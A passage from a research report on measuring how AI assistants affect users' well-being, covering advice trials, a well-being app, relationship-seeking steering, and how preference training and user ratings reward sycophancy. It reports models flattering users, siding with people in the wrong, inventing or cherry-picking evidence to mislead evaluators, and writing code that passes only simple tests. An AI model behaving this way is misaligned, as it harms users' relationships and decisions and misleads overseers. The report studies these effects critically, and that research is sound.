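For a relationship, the evaluator can ask whether the two people have spoken, who got in touch, and how close the user feels. A common one-item measure of closeness shows seven pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees, and the user picks the pair that best fits the relationship. With consent, the evaluator can also ask the other person, who may have a different view of how well the relationship was repaired. Renewed closeness is sometimes a bad result, such as when a user wanted help leaving a partner who frightens them.

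These outcomes have no published norms and are hard to compare across users with different problems, but they are the most likely to change if the advice made any difference.

### Minutes, weeks or months

Measurements taken within minutes can show whether a conversation calmed someone down, which is useful if that was the aim, but they show little about later effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions over three weeks. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic assistant than after talking to the neutral one, but over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point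 scale, d = 0.20), and their emotional well-being was no better.

A few weeks is long enough for people to act on advice and see a first result, but some effects may take longer to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, feelings of competence and autonomy did not differ between the groups at the end of two weeks. When 442 participants answered again two weeks later, both feelings were higher in the group that had spent longer without AI. The effect may have been delayed, or the people who answered again may have differed from those who did not.

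Studies lasting months better capture how a person's life is going, but they are rarely experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier social use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being later, but it did predict heavier use later, which was associated with less time spent with people and slightly lower well-being. These indirect links were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn first and then turned to the chatbot.

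An evaluator can decide how long to follow users by working out how the effect would come about. Hanna's friend will reply within days, but it may take months to learn whether the friendship has survived. A practical schedule is to measure before the conversation, immediately afterwards, two to four weeks later and, if the budget allows, after three to six months.

### The UK AI Security Institute's advice trial

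The largest experiment on personal advice in this report is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The participants were 2,302 adults chosen to be representative of the UK population. Each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025, and about 95% returned two to three weeks later.

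The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model was told to follow good safety practice, whether it was told to give concrete advice, and whether it received personal details such as the participant's questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest.

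At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no reliable difference. A model judge rated the stakes of the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% still said they had followed the advice.

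In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice. The model gave advice about hobbies too, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Someone it told to try a new recipe could truthfully say they had done so, even if they would have cooked it anyway. Others may have remembered the conversation vaguely, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Given the control figure, 76% cannot be read as the share of people whose behaviour the AI changed. The gap of 16 percentage points is a better guide to what personal advice added, but it relies on what people reported, and the two groups received different kinds and amounts of advice. To measure changed behaviour, an evaluator would ask people before the conversation what they intended to do, and would include a group with similar problems who received no advice. The evaluator would later ask everyone the same concrete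 question, such as whether they had asked their manager for a meeting.

For well-being, Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby, which is not surprising because problems are less pleasant to talk about. Two to three weeks later, they scored 0.02 lower (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). At follow-up, the groups whose model had personal details about them scored 0.05 higher than those whose model did not, but did no better than the control group.

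People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they had not. However, the same was true for advice about hobbies, where the link was if anything stronger. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something both follow suggestions and start to feel better.

The trial is good evidence that one conversation about a problem gives no lasting benefit over one about a hobby. It did not test whether AI advice is better than no conversation or advice from a friend, because every participant talked to the AI. The combined score may also have hidden narrower effects. It drew on 90 items, including ones about sleep and job satisfaction, so a repaired friendship could easily have changed it too little to detect.

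### The Flourish trial

Flourish is an app built to improve well-being. Its chatbot, Sunnie, talks to users about how they feel and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or to wait for access. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

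| | App users, start → week 6 | Waiting group, start → week 6 | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (3 to 9) | 5.58 → 5.10 | 5.60 → 5.40 | −0.28 |
| Belonging on campus (0 to 10) | 5.64 → 6.11 | 5.61 → 5.68 | +0.40 |

Loneliness fell in both groups, as might be expected when students settle into a term. It fell by 0.48 points among students with the app and by 0.20 points among those without it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the app's effect. The difference of 0.28 points is about 0.17 standard deviations, equivalent to roughly one student in four changing one of the three loneliness answers by one step. The difference in belonging is about 0.19 standard deviations.

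Cachia and colleagues report standardised coefficients of −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. These describe how fast the groups diverged over time, so they can't be compared directly with d.

The app users also did better on positive mood, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, but not on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress. For the outcomes that improved, the p values for the difference between the groups over time were between 0.02 and 0.05. None of these differences would remain significant after a standard correction for testing 12 outcomes. The waiting group also knew it did not have the app, so some of the difference may come from app users expecting to feel better. On this evidence, Flourish probably helps a little, but a larger independent trial could plausibly find no effect.

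Taking assistants away lowered loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial, while adding Sunnie lowered it here. Both findings can be true because Sunnie suggests contacting other people, while a general assistant can make it unnecessary to ask them for help.

### What size of effect should count

A statistically significant effect may still be too small to be worth acting on. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, gives 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change on the WHO-5. That threshold applies to an individual's score and is too strict for the average change in a large group, where some people may change a great deal and most not at all.

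A small shift in the average can affect many people. Suppose that WHO-5 scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and an assistant lowers everyone's score by 2 points, which is a d of 0.1. The share of users below 50, a level that usually calls for a closer look, would rise from about 30.9% to 34.5%, or about 36 more people per thousand.

Before the trial, evaluators should therefore decide on the smallest effect that would change their decision, expressed in points on the scale. The threshold for harm can reasonably be lower than the one for benefit, especially if many users never asked for a product that affects their well-being. The threshold for benefit should also depend on how much time the product takes. Flourish took most students perhaps 5 to 20 minutes a week, so a gain of 0.17 standard deviations would be worthwhile if it held up. The same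 gain from an hour a day would be poor, because most people could benefit more from spending that hour with a friend.

Interpreting a finding of "no difference" requires the same threshold. The interval in the advice trial excludes lasting differences larger than about 0.07 in either direction, which is precise enough for readers who care only about effects of 0.1 or more. An interval from −0.3 to 0.3 would also include zero, but it would not rule out a useful benefit or a worrying harm.

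### Averages that hide a harmed minority

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users gain 2 points on the WHO-5 and the other 100 lose 12. The average rises by 0.6 points, so the assistant would look harmless or slightly good in a report that gave only the average.

Evaluators should therefore also count how many people got clearly worse in each group. Luettgau and colleagues did this with two-item versions of the PHQ and GAD, each scored from 0 to 6. They counted people whose score rose by at least 2 points, and people who started below 3, the usual threshold for further assessment, and later reached it. About 6% to 8% of participants got worse by these measures, and the rates were similar in all nine groups.

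Comparison with the control group shows that the figures mostly reflect how often people's symptoms get worse over a few weeks anyway. Without that comparison, the AI might have appeared to harm one user in fourteen. But the control group had only about 250 people, so a true increase from 7% to 9% would have been well within the range of chance. An increase of that size would affect two million people on a service with a hundred million users.

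The participants also had unusual protection, because a separate model checked each reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful. Later review suggested that without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The researchers deliberately studied one short conversation in the general population rather than long or crisis-related use, so the trial can't rule out harm to the users of most concern.

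### Ceilings, habituation and shifting standards

A scale cannot record an improvement in someone who already has the top score. *Transdiagnostic group CBT vs. standard group CBT*, the plan for a trial with psychiatric patients, repeats a claim that the WHO-5 has no ceiling effect. That may be right for patients, who tend to start with low scores, but a user who starts at 92 out of 100 can't gain 10 points. Symptom scales such as the PHQ have plenty of room to show harm in a general sample but little room to show a benefit, because most people already score near zero.

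A floor, where scores start too low to fall much further, is sometimes a convenient explanation for finding no effect. Evaluators can check it against the starting scores. The Flourish students began with an average negative mood of about 13 on a scale from 0 to 36, so they had room to improve, and the lack of an effect on negative mood needs another explanation.

Habituation is a different problem, because a real benefit fades as people get used to it. Evaluators who measure only at the end can't tell a benefit that faded from one that never existed. Ibrahim and colleagues measured after every session and found that mood stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks, while participants felt increasingly understood by the AI. Evaluators can also look for fading novelty in usage data, such as the share of students who opened Flourish at least once, which fell from 96% in the first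 two weeks to 76% in the last two.

People may also change the standard by which they judge their lives. Someone who talks every other day to an assistant that always seems to understand them may start to find an ordinary friend disappointing, although the friend has not changed. Results from Ibrahim and colleagues fit this account. Users of the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, but were less satisfied with that time. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 for the neutral assistant. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. However, nobody observed the users' conversations with friends, so it is possible that these actually got worse.

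To test whether people's standard for friendship has shifted, researchers can ask them to rate the same imaginary friendship at the start and end of the study, such as one in which a friend listens for ten minutes and then changes the subject. If users of one assistant rate the friendship lower at the end and users of the other do not, the standard has shifted. Counts of visits and calls also help, because they depend less on what people have come to expect.

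### Emotional dependence

Well-being and emotional dependence can rise together. A man who lives alone may sleep better because he talks to a chatbot every night, and may also dread nights when it is unavailable. A well-being scale would record only the better sleep, so evaluators need to measure dependence separately.

Scales vary in how well they cover both the need for the assistant and the distress at being without it. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) translates a scale of dependence on language models that usefully separates "relationship dependency" from reliance on the model for decisions and tasks. But the relationship items include treating the model as a genuine companion and feeling less alone because of it, and a person could agree with both yet not be distressed if the service closed. Some statements that Chen and colleagues drafted for HAABI, such as feeling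 sad and anxious about losing the emotional connection with the AI, are closer to the definition.

Even an item about distress can reflect practical rather than emotional reliance. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who called themselves dependent agreed somewhat more than others that they felt uneasy, anxious or upset when they could not use a chatbot. Yet some described slight distress at having nothing to double-check their decisions with. Evaluators should follow such an item with a question about what the person misses, because "I get less done" and "I have nobody to talk to" call for different responses.

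Measuring how much people use AI is a poor substitute for asking these questions. The self-described dependent users in that survey typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week, but the length of their sessions did not differ significantly. Most of the dependent users denied being emotionally dependent, so frequent use mainly identified people who relied on chatbots for practical help. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, going without AI did not reduce loneliness more for people who had used it for more hours a day than for lighter users. A light user can also be dependent, such as someone who sends an AI companion three messages at bedtime and can't sleep without a reply.

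The most direct test of dependence is to interrupt access to the assistant. Zhao and colleagues' trial did this incidentally, and two weeks without AI did not detectably worsen people's mood on average. But everyone who took part had agreed to give it up for money, so the most dependent users may not have joined. A trial designed to measure dependence would ask about distress on the first, third and seventh days, and about what people did instead. It could also ask another group to give up a different useful tool, such as a maps app, to separate emotional need from inconvenience. Evaluators should not run this test on anyone who uses the assistant to get through a crisis.

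## Why user ratings mislead for assistants trained on human preferences

Developers still compare assistants largely by how much people like them, because asking for a star rating costs far less than following users for weeks or taking their assistant away. When an assistant was trained with RLHF, they are judging it by the same kind of approval used to train it.

User ratings are a less independent check on an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) than on a product that wasn't repeatedly adjusted to earn high ratings. RLHF strengthens whatever people approve of, which includes accurate answers but also praise, confidence and agreement, and the users who later rate the assistant respond to the same things. Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not this bias, because most people like being told they are right.

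### A toy model of ratings

Suppose that the average rating of an assistant has only two parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{benefit} + \text{appeal}$$

Benefit is how much better off the assistant leaves its users, and appeal is everything else about it that pleases them. All the numbers in this model are invented. Across the assistants a developer could release, benefit has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal has a standard deviation of 2, because flattery is easier to add than good judgment. The benefit predicted by one extra rating point is then

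$$\frac{\sigma_B^2 + \rho\,\sigma_B\sigma_A}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_A^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_B\sigma_A}$$

where $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_A$ are the two standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between benefit and appeal.

| | Benefit and appeal independent | Correlation of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit predicted by one extra rating point | 0.2 | about −0.08 |
| Expected benefit of an assistant rated 3 points above average | 0.6 above average | 0.23 below average |
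| Chance that the better-rated of two assistants is the more beneficial (bell-curve scores) | 65% | 46% |

If benefit and appeal are independent, appeal accounts for four fifths of any lead in the ratings. The better-rated assistant is still the more beneficial one on average, so a developer with no better evidence should use the ratings. If the correlation between benefit and appeal is −0.6, the better-rated assistant is on average the less beneficial one, and choosing at random would work slightly better than choosing by ratings.

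In this example, the prediction turns negative once the correlation falls below −0.5. If appeal varied less than benefit, no correlation could make the prediction negative. This is probably why ratings mislead less about programming help, where the code either runs or doesn't, than about advice on a quarrel. The real values are unknown in both cases.

Choosing highly rated assistants creates a negative correlation between appeal and benefit only if the same change to an answer raises its appeal and lowers its benefit. In the simulated shop used by Liang and colleagues, for example, an assistant could please customers by falsely claiming that a television had the resolution they wanted. A warm tone, however, can make an answer more appealing without making it less beneficial.

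### Relationship-seeking assistants over a month

The best evidence that an assistant can appeal to users without benefiting them comes from two trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes, to strengthen one trait. In these trials the trait was relationship-seeking, which covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of investment in the user.

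The researchers applied the vector to one model, Llama 3.1 70B, at five strengths. These ranged from −1, which made the model cold and formal, through 0, which left it unchanged, to +1, which made it very warm and sociable. Steering allows finer control than written instructions, and users can't easily override it in conversation. In a preliminary study with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with the vector's strength, and the text stayed coherent.

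In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person used, whether they discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later, bringing the total to 3,534.

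The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was, first session (0 to 100) | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month (0 to 100) | +0.2, indistinguishable from zero |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
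| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The 11-point lead shrank because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19. More than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like assistants they had not much liked at first.

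Attachment grew over the same month. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. These ratings rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions of the assistant, and faster with relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the assistant. Meanwhile, they felt less understood by it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research, although they do not claim participants were addicted.

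The pattern also appeared in individual participants, about 23% of whom came to want the assistant more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one more such case for every 23 people than relationship-avoiding versions did. These are trends in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses.

A behavioural test gave less clear support. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their assistant, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately relationship-seeking version, but many people also said goodbye to the most relationship-avoiding one, so the rate of goodbyes did not differ on average between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

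Engagement and attachment both peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. In the same study, a model judge scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose over that period, and the typical 2025 model matched a strength of about 0.28. Developers who kept adjusting their models to make better first impressions would have reason to move closer to 0.5.

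A developer who compared these assistants on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking ones later. Waiting a month would have corrected most of that error. The relationship-seeking assistants would still have scored 4 points higher, although users' health was no better. In the toy model, this looks more like the independent case than the negative one, because relationship-seeking versions did not leave people measurably worse off than cold ones. It is uncertain whether either was better than no assistant, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the daily or single-conversation trials.

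The comparison between topics came closer to the negative case. In the first session, people who discussed personal matters rated the assistant 3.9 points more likeable than those who discussed politics, but after four weeks their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower. This difference is very small and would matter mainly if it kept growing, and four weeks is too short to tell whether it would.

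### Sycophantic personal advice

Unlike relationship-seeking, which is mostly a matter of manner, sycophancy affects the advice an assistant gives. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues was one of five studies of sycophancy with 3,075 people in the United States. All the assistants in these studies ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic assistant actively affirmed the user's views and reasoning, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side.

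The first study asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They valued emotional support (d = 0.77) and support for their self-esteem (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. They had no clear preference about who provided practical advice and new perspectives. In the second study, 391 people talked to one of the assistants and then rated it. The sycophantic assistant scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73), the two kinds of support that people in the first study preferred to get from someone close to them. It did not score higher on practical advice (d = 0.07).

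In the third study, 592 people had a single conversation with an assistant and then reported what they expected from a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt less need to discuss the problem further (d = 0.26).

The fourth was the three-week trial, in which satisfaction with social contact fell (d = 0.20) but time spent with other people did not. The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result needs replication. Only one of the four primary outcomes differed reliably. Users of the sycophantic assistant were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to people close to them. There was no reliable difference in how understood by other people, how intellectually humble or how superior to the average person they felt.

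In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, in random order and without labels. Asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who relied on this comparison would release the sycophantic assistant, even though it reduced social satisfaction in the longer trial.

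In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how sycophancy affects quarrels. They first tested 11 widely used models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

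Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic assistant for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic one ended up about 1 point more convinced, on a 7-point scale, that they were in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

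Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. They also reported more trust in the assistant's competence and integrity, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. An evaluator who measured trust but not reliance would have counted the higher trust as an improvement. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

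Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of what the user had done, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. They had tried neutral replies but found that people often read these as approval. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral comparison in an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant neither increased blame towards the other person nor reduced perspective-taking. The two studies don't contradict each other, because blame and perspective-taking are different from willingness to apologise. Still, Hanna's quarrel would probably have gone better with an assistant that challenged her than with one that stayed neutral.

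### How preference training changes the answers

These experiments show what happens once an assistant is sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when preference training makes it so in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They treat training as a reweighting of the answers that the original model could have given:

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r}$$

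Suppose an answer has reward $r$ and the developer trains on that reward with strength $\beta$. For users with a false belief, sycophancy increases exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher for answers that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it. When $\beta$ is small, comparing the average rewards is enough.

As an invented example, suppose that a model agrees with a false belief in 40% of its answers, every agreeing answer earns 1 point more reward than every correction, and $\beta$ is 1. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to about 64%. If the original model agreed only 2% of the time, the share would rise to about 5%, so a model that already has a high probability of answering correctly is partly protected. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers earn less on average.

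The formula also means that training reduces sycophancy when raters reward corrections, so whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the raters. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on a notable share of their test questions.

An earlier experiment showed that preference training can also make factual errors harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how models answered questions about a long text and wrote programs before and after this training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

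Training raised evaluators' approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but hardly made the work more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the text, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed on other cases.

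This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and three minutes is too short to read a text of about 5,000 tokens properly. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem as a stand-in for human judgment. Still, the reading task clearly shows approval rising without an increase in benefit, and it involved no emotional appeal. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result for a simulated shop. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers earned the top rating, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common.

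The best-known case in a commercial product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

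Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. The comparison relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, stated preferences and usage, so OpenAI used the same kind of signal to help train the model and to decide whether to release it. The results looked good, as did those of the automated tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user results and released the model.

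OpenAI wrote in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behaviour even if user comparisons looked good. The episode is limited evidence about RLHF because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and called its explanation an early assessment. Its account also suggests that a well-chosen reward can restrain sycophancy.

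Other developers have since run into the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes how a team trained models to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up. When the team compared versions of its chatbot, these predictions mostly agreed with its existing reward model, but two measures of approval can agree because they share the same bias. The team found the predictions unsuitable as a direct training target. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team now uses the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies.

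*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. It trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on preferences collected in 2023. One learned from everyone's preferences together, and the other also learned from each person's own. Two years later, 530 of the people who gave those preferences, from 52 countries, talked to both versions, the original model and a fourth model that received information about them in its instructions. They did not know which was which.

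People rated the two preference-trained versions 4.3 and 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. A model judge scored these versions as more sycophantic (by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale), more relationship-seeking (0.63) and more specific to the user's question (0.46). People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of any of these traits, even after the researchers controlled for reply length.

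Specificity was most strongly linked to preference. Each extra point went with 4.9 more points of preference, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the changes that training produced gives about 2.2 points of preference from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. This is a rough calculation based on correlations, but it suggests that training raised preference through a mixture of benefit and appeal, as the toy model assumes. The researchers did not track how the advice turned out for participants.

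Records of what people did would not have shown which model was best either. People gave their highest rating to the model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

### What can be said for ratings

Some ratings are easier to inflate than others. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the relationship-seeking assistants more engaging but no more helpful, and were no healthier for using them. They also rated personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful over the month than political ones, although they liked the personal ones more at first. In both cases, the helpfulness rating matched the health outcomes more closely than the likeability or engagement rating did.

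Users in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues rated sycophantic conversations as more helpful than neutral ones. But the sycophantic assistant had almost no advantage in practical advice or new perspectives when users rated these separately from emotional support. A sensible and easy improvement is therefore to replace "How helpful was this?" with more specific questions, such as "Did you learn anything that changes what you will do?" Specific questions won't catch every problem, though. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators only whether an answer was correct, and the trained models still misled the evaluators.

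A more basic objection is that people may value comfort for itself. Someone who can't sleep after a bereavement may not want three balanced perspectives. In the steering trials, people were about 2.5 points happier on a 100-point scale after a conversation with a relationship-seeking assistant than after one with a relationship-avoiding assistant, although this advantage faded. If feeling better for an evening is good for a person, as hedonists hold, then some of what the toy model counts as appeal is a benefit. An evaluator who dismisses that benefit is imposing a theory of well-being on the user.

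This objection seems right about comfort but weaker about sycophancy. People can be comforted without being told they were right, and participants in the first study by Ibrahim and colleagues said they would rather get emotional support from people close to them. Sycophancy can also harm people other than the user. Hanna's friend has a stake in the quarrel, but she doesn't get to rate the reply.

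Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose between a "concierge" that does what they say, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, and a "coach" that challenges them. A coach would have to explain why it disagrees, and the user could overrule it. This would reduce the risk of paternalism and the risk that people stop using an assistant that lectures them. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that choice is enough, because most people in their fifth study chose the sycophantic assistant. But those people had exchanged only a few messages with each of three unlabelled assistants. Before choosing, participants in a fairer test would learn what each assistant does and what happened to people who used it for three weeks. If most still chose the sycophantic one, it would be much harder to say that they were mistaken about what they wanted.

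### Isolating the effect of preference training

The experiments with users do not show that RLHF caused the observed effects. Kirk and colleagues steered a model's internal activity, and Ibrahim and colleagues gave GPT-4o different instructions. Cheng and colleagues compared finished products with people, and those products may have learned to flatter from their initial training text or from example answers written by contractors.

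The case against RLHF therefore combines two kinds of evidence. *PRISM-X* and the work of Wen and colleagues show that preference training can make models more sycophantic or more convincing when they are wrong. The steering and sycophancy trials show how such behaviour affects users. Combining these findings is reasonable but probably overstates the size of the effect, because training raised sycophancy by half a point on a 10-point scale in *PRISM-X*, whereas the user trials compared assistants that researchers had deliberately made very different.

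A direct test would be to train one base model with different rewards and randomly assign the resulting assistants to users. Liang and colleagues came closest with their simulated shop. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after simulated outcomes, using 10,000 comparisons for each. Customers' immediate ratings of the two hardly differed.

Liang and colleagues scored the outcome of each purchase by whether the product met the customer's requirement and how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and the best possible purchase scored 1. Customers of the assistant trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing. Customers of the other assistant averaged 0.43. The regret rate was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with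 the second.

For the assistant trained on outcomes, customers who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases. The researchers found no reliable link between ratings and purchase quality for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. This is what one would expect if training on a rating makes it less informative, but finding a reliable correlation in only one group does not prove that the correlations differ.

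A language model replaced human raters in making the comparisons used for training, and participants chose from a few fixed questions with prepared answers. Participants also learned the outcome within minutes, which is rarely possible with personal advice. The experiment shows that the choice of reward can have a large effect, but it does not establish how large the effect is in an ordinary assistant.

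A fuller version of the test would use at least three copies of the same base model:

- one with no preference training
- one trained on choices that people make as soon as they have read two answers
- one trained on choices that people make weeks later, after acting on the advice

The developer would use the same prompts, number of comparisons and amount of training for the second and third copies. Answers should also be similar in length, because in *PRISM-X* each additional 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 57% higher odds that people would choose it. Each user would then talk to one of the three copies for several weeks, and the evaluator would record users' immediate ratings and later outcomes.

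If the copy trained on immediate choices earned the best ratings on the first day but left users no better off than the other copies did, the usual preference training would be inflating the ratings used to judge it. If it earned the best ratings and also left users better off, immediate approval would be a better guide to user benefit than its critics think. The developer should train each copy several times, since two training runs with the same reward can produce somewhat different assistants.

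The third copy would take the most work to train, because thousands of people would have to act on advice and report back. Shapira and colleagues suggest an easier alternative, which keeps the immediate reward but subtracts a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level in the base model. Comparing a copy trained this way with the one trained on the unaltered reward would show how much of the high ratings, and of any harm, comes from agreement.

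## Designing a fair comparison between assistants

The copies in that proposed test would differ only in their training, whereas products differ in model, instructions, memory, speed, brand and the kind of person who picks them. An evaluator comparing two products has to decide which of these differences to test and hold the rest constant.

### Choosing the comparison group

A developer deciding whether to replace assistant A with assistant B needs a trial that compares the two. That trial can't show whether a school should give pupils an assistant at all, because two assistants that both make people lonelier may score the same. The school needs a comparison group without an assistant.

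The best-known trial in this area compared only versions of one assistant. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and analysed results from 981 of them. They randomly assigned each participant to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants were on average less lonely at the end, but every group used the chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial whether the chatbot caused this. In the Flourish trial, students on the waiting list also became less lonely, without using the app.

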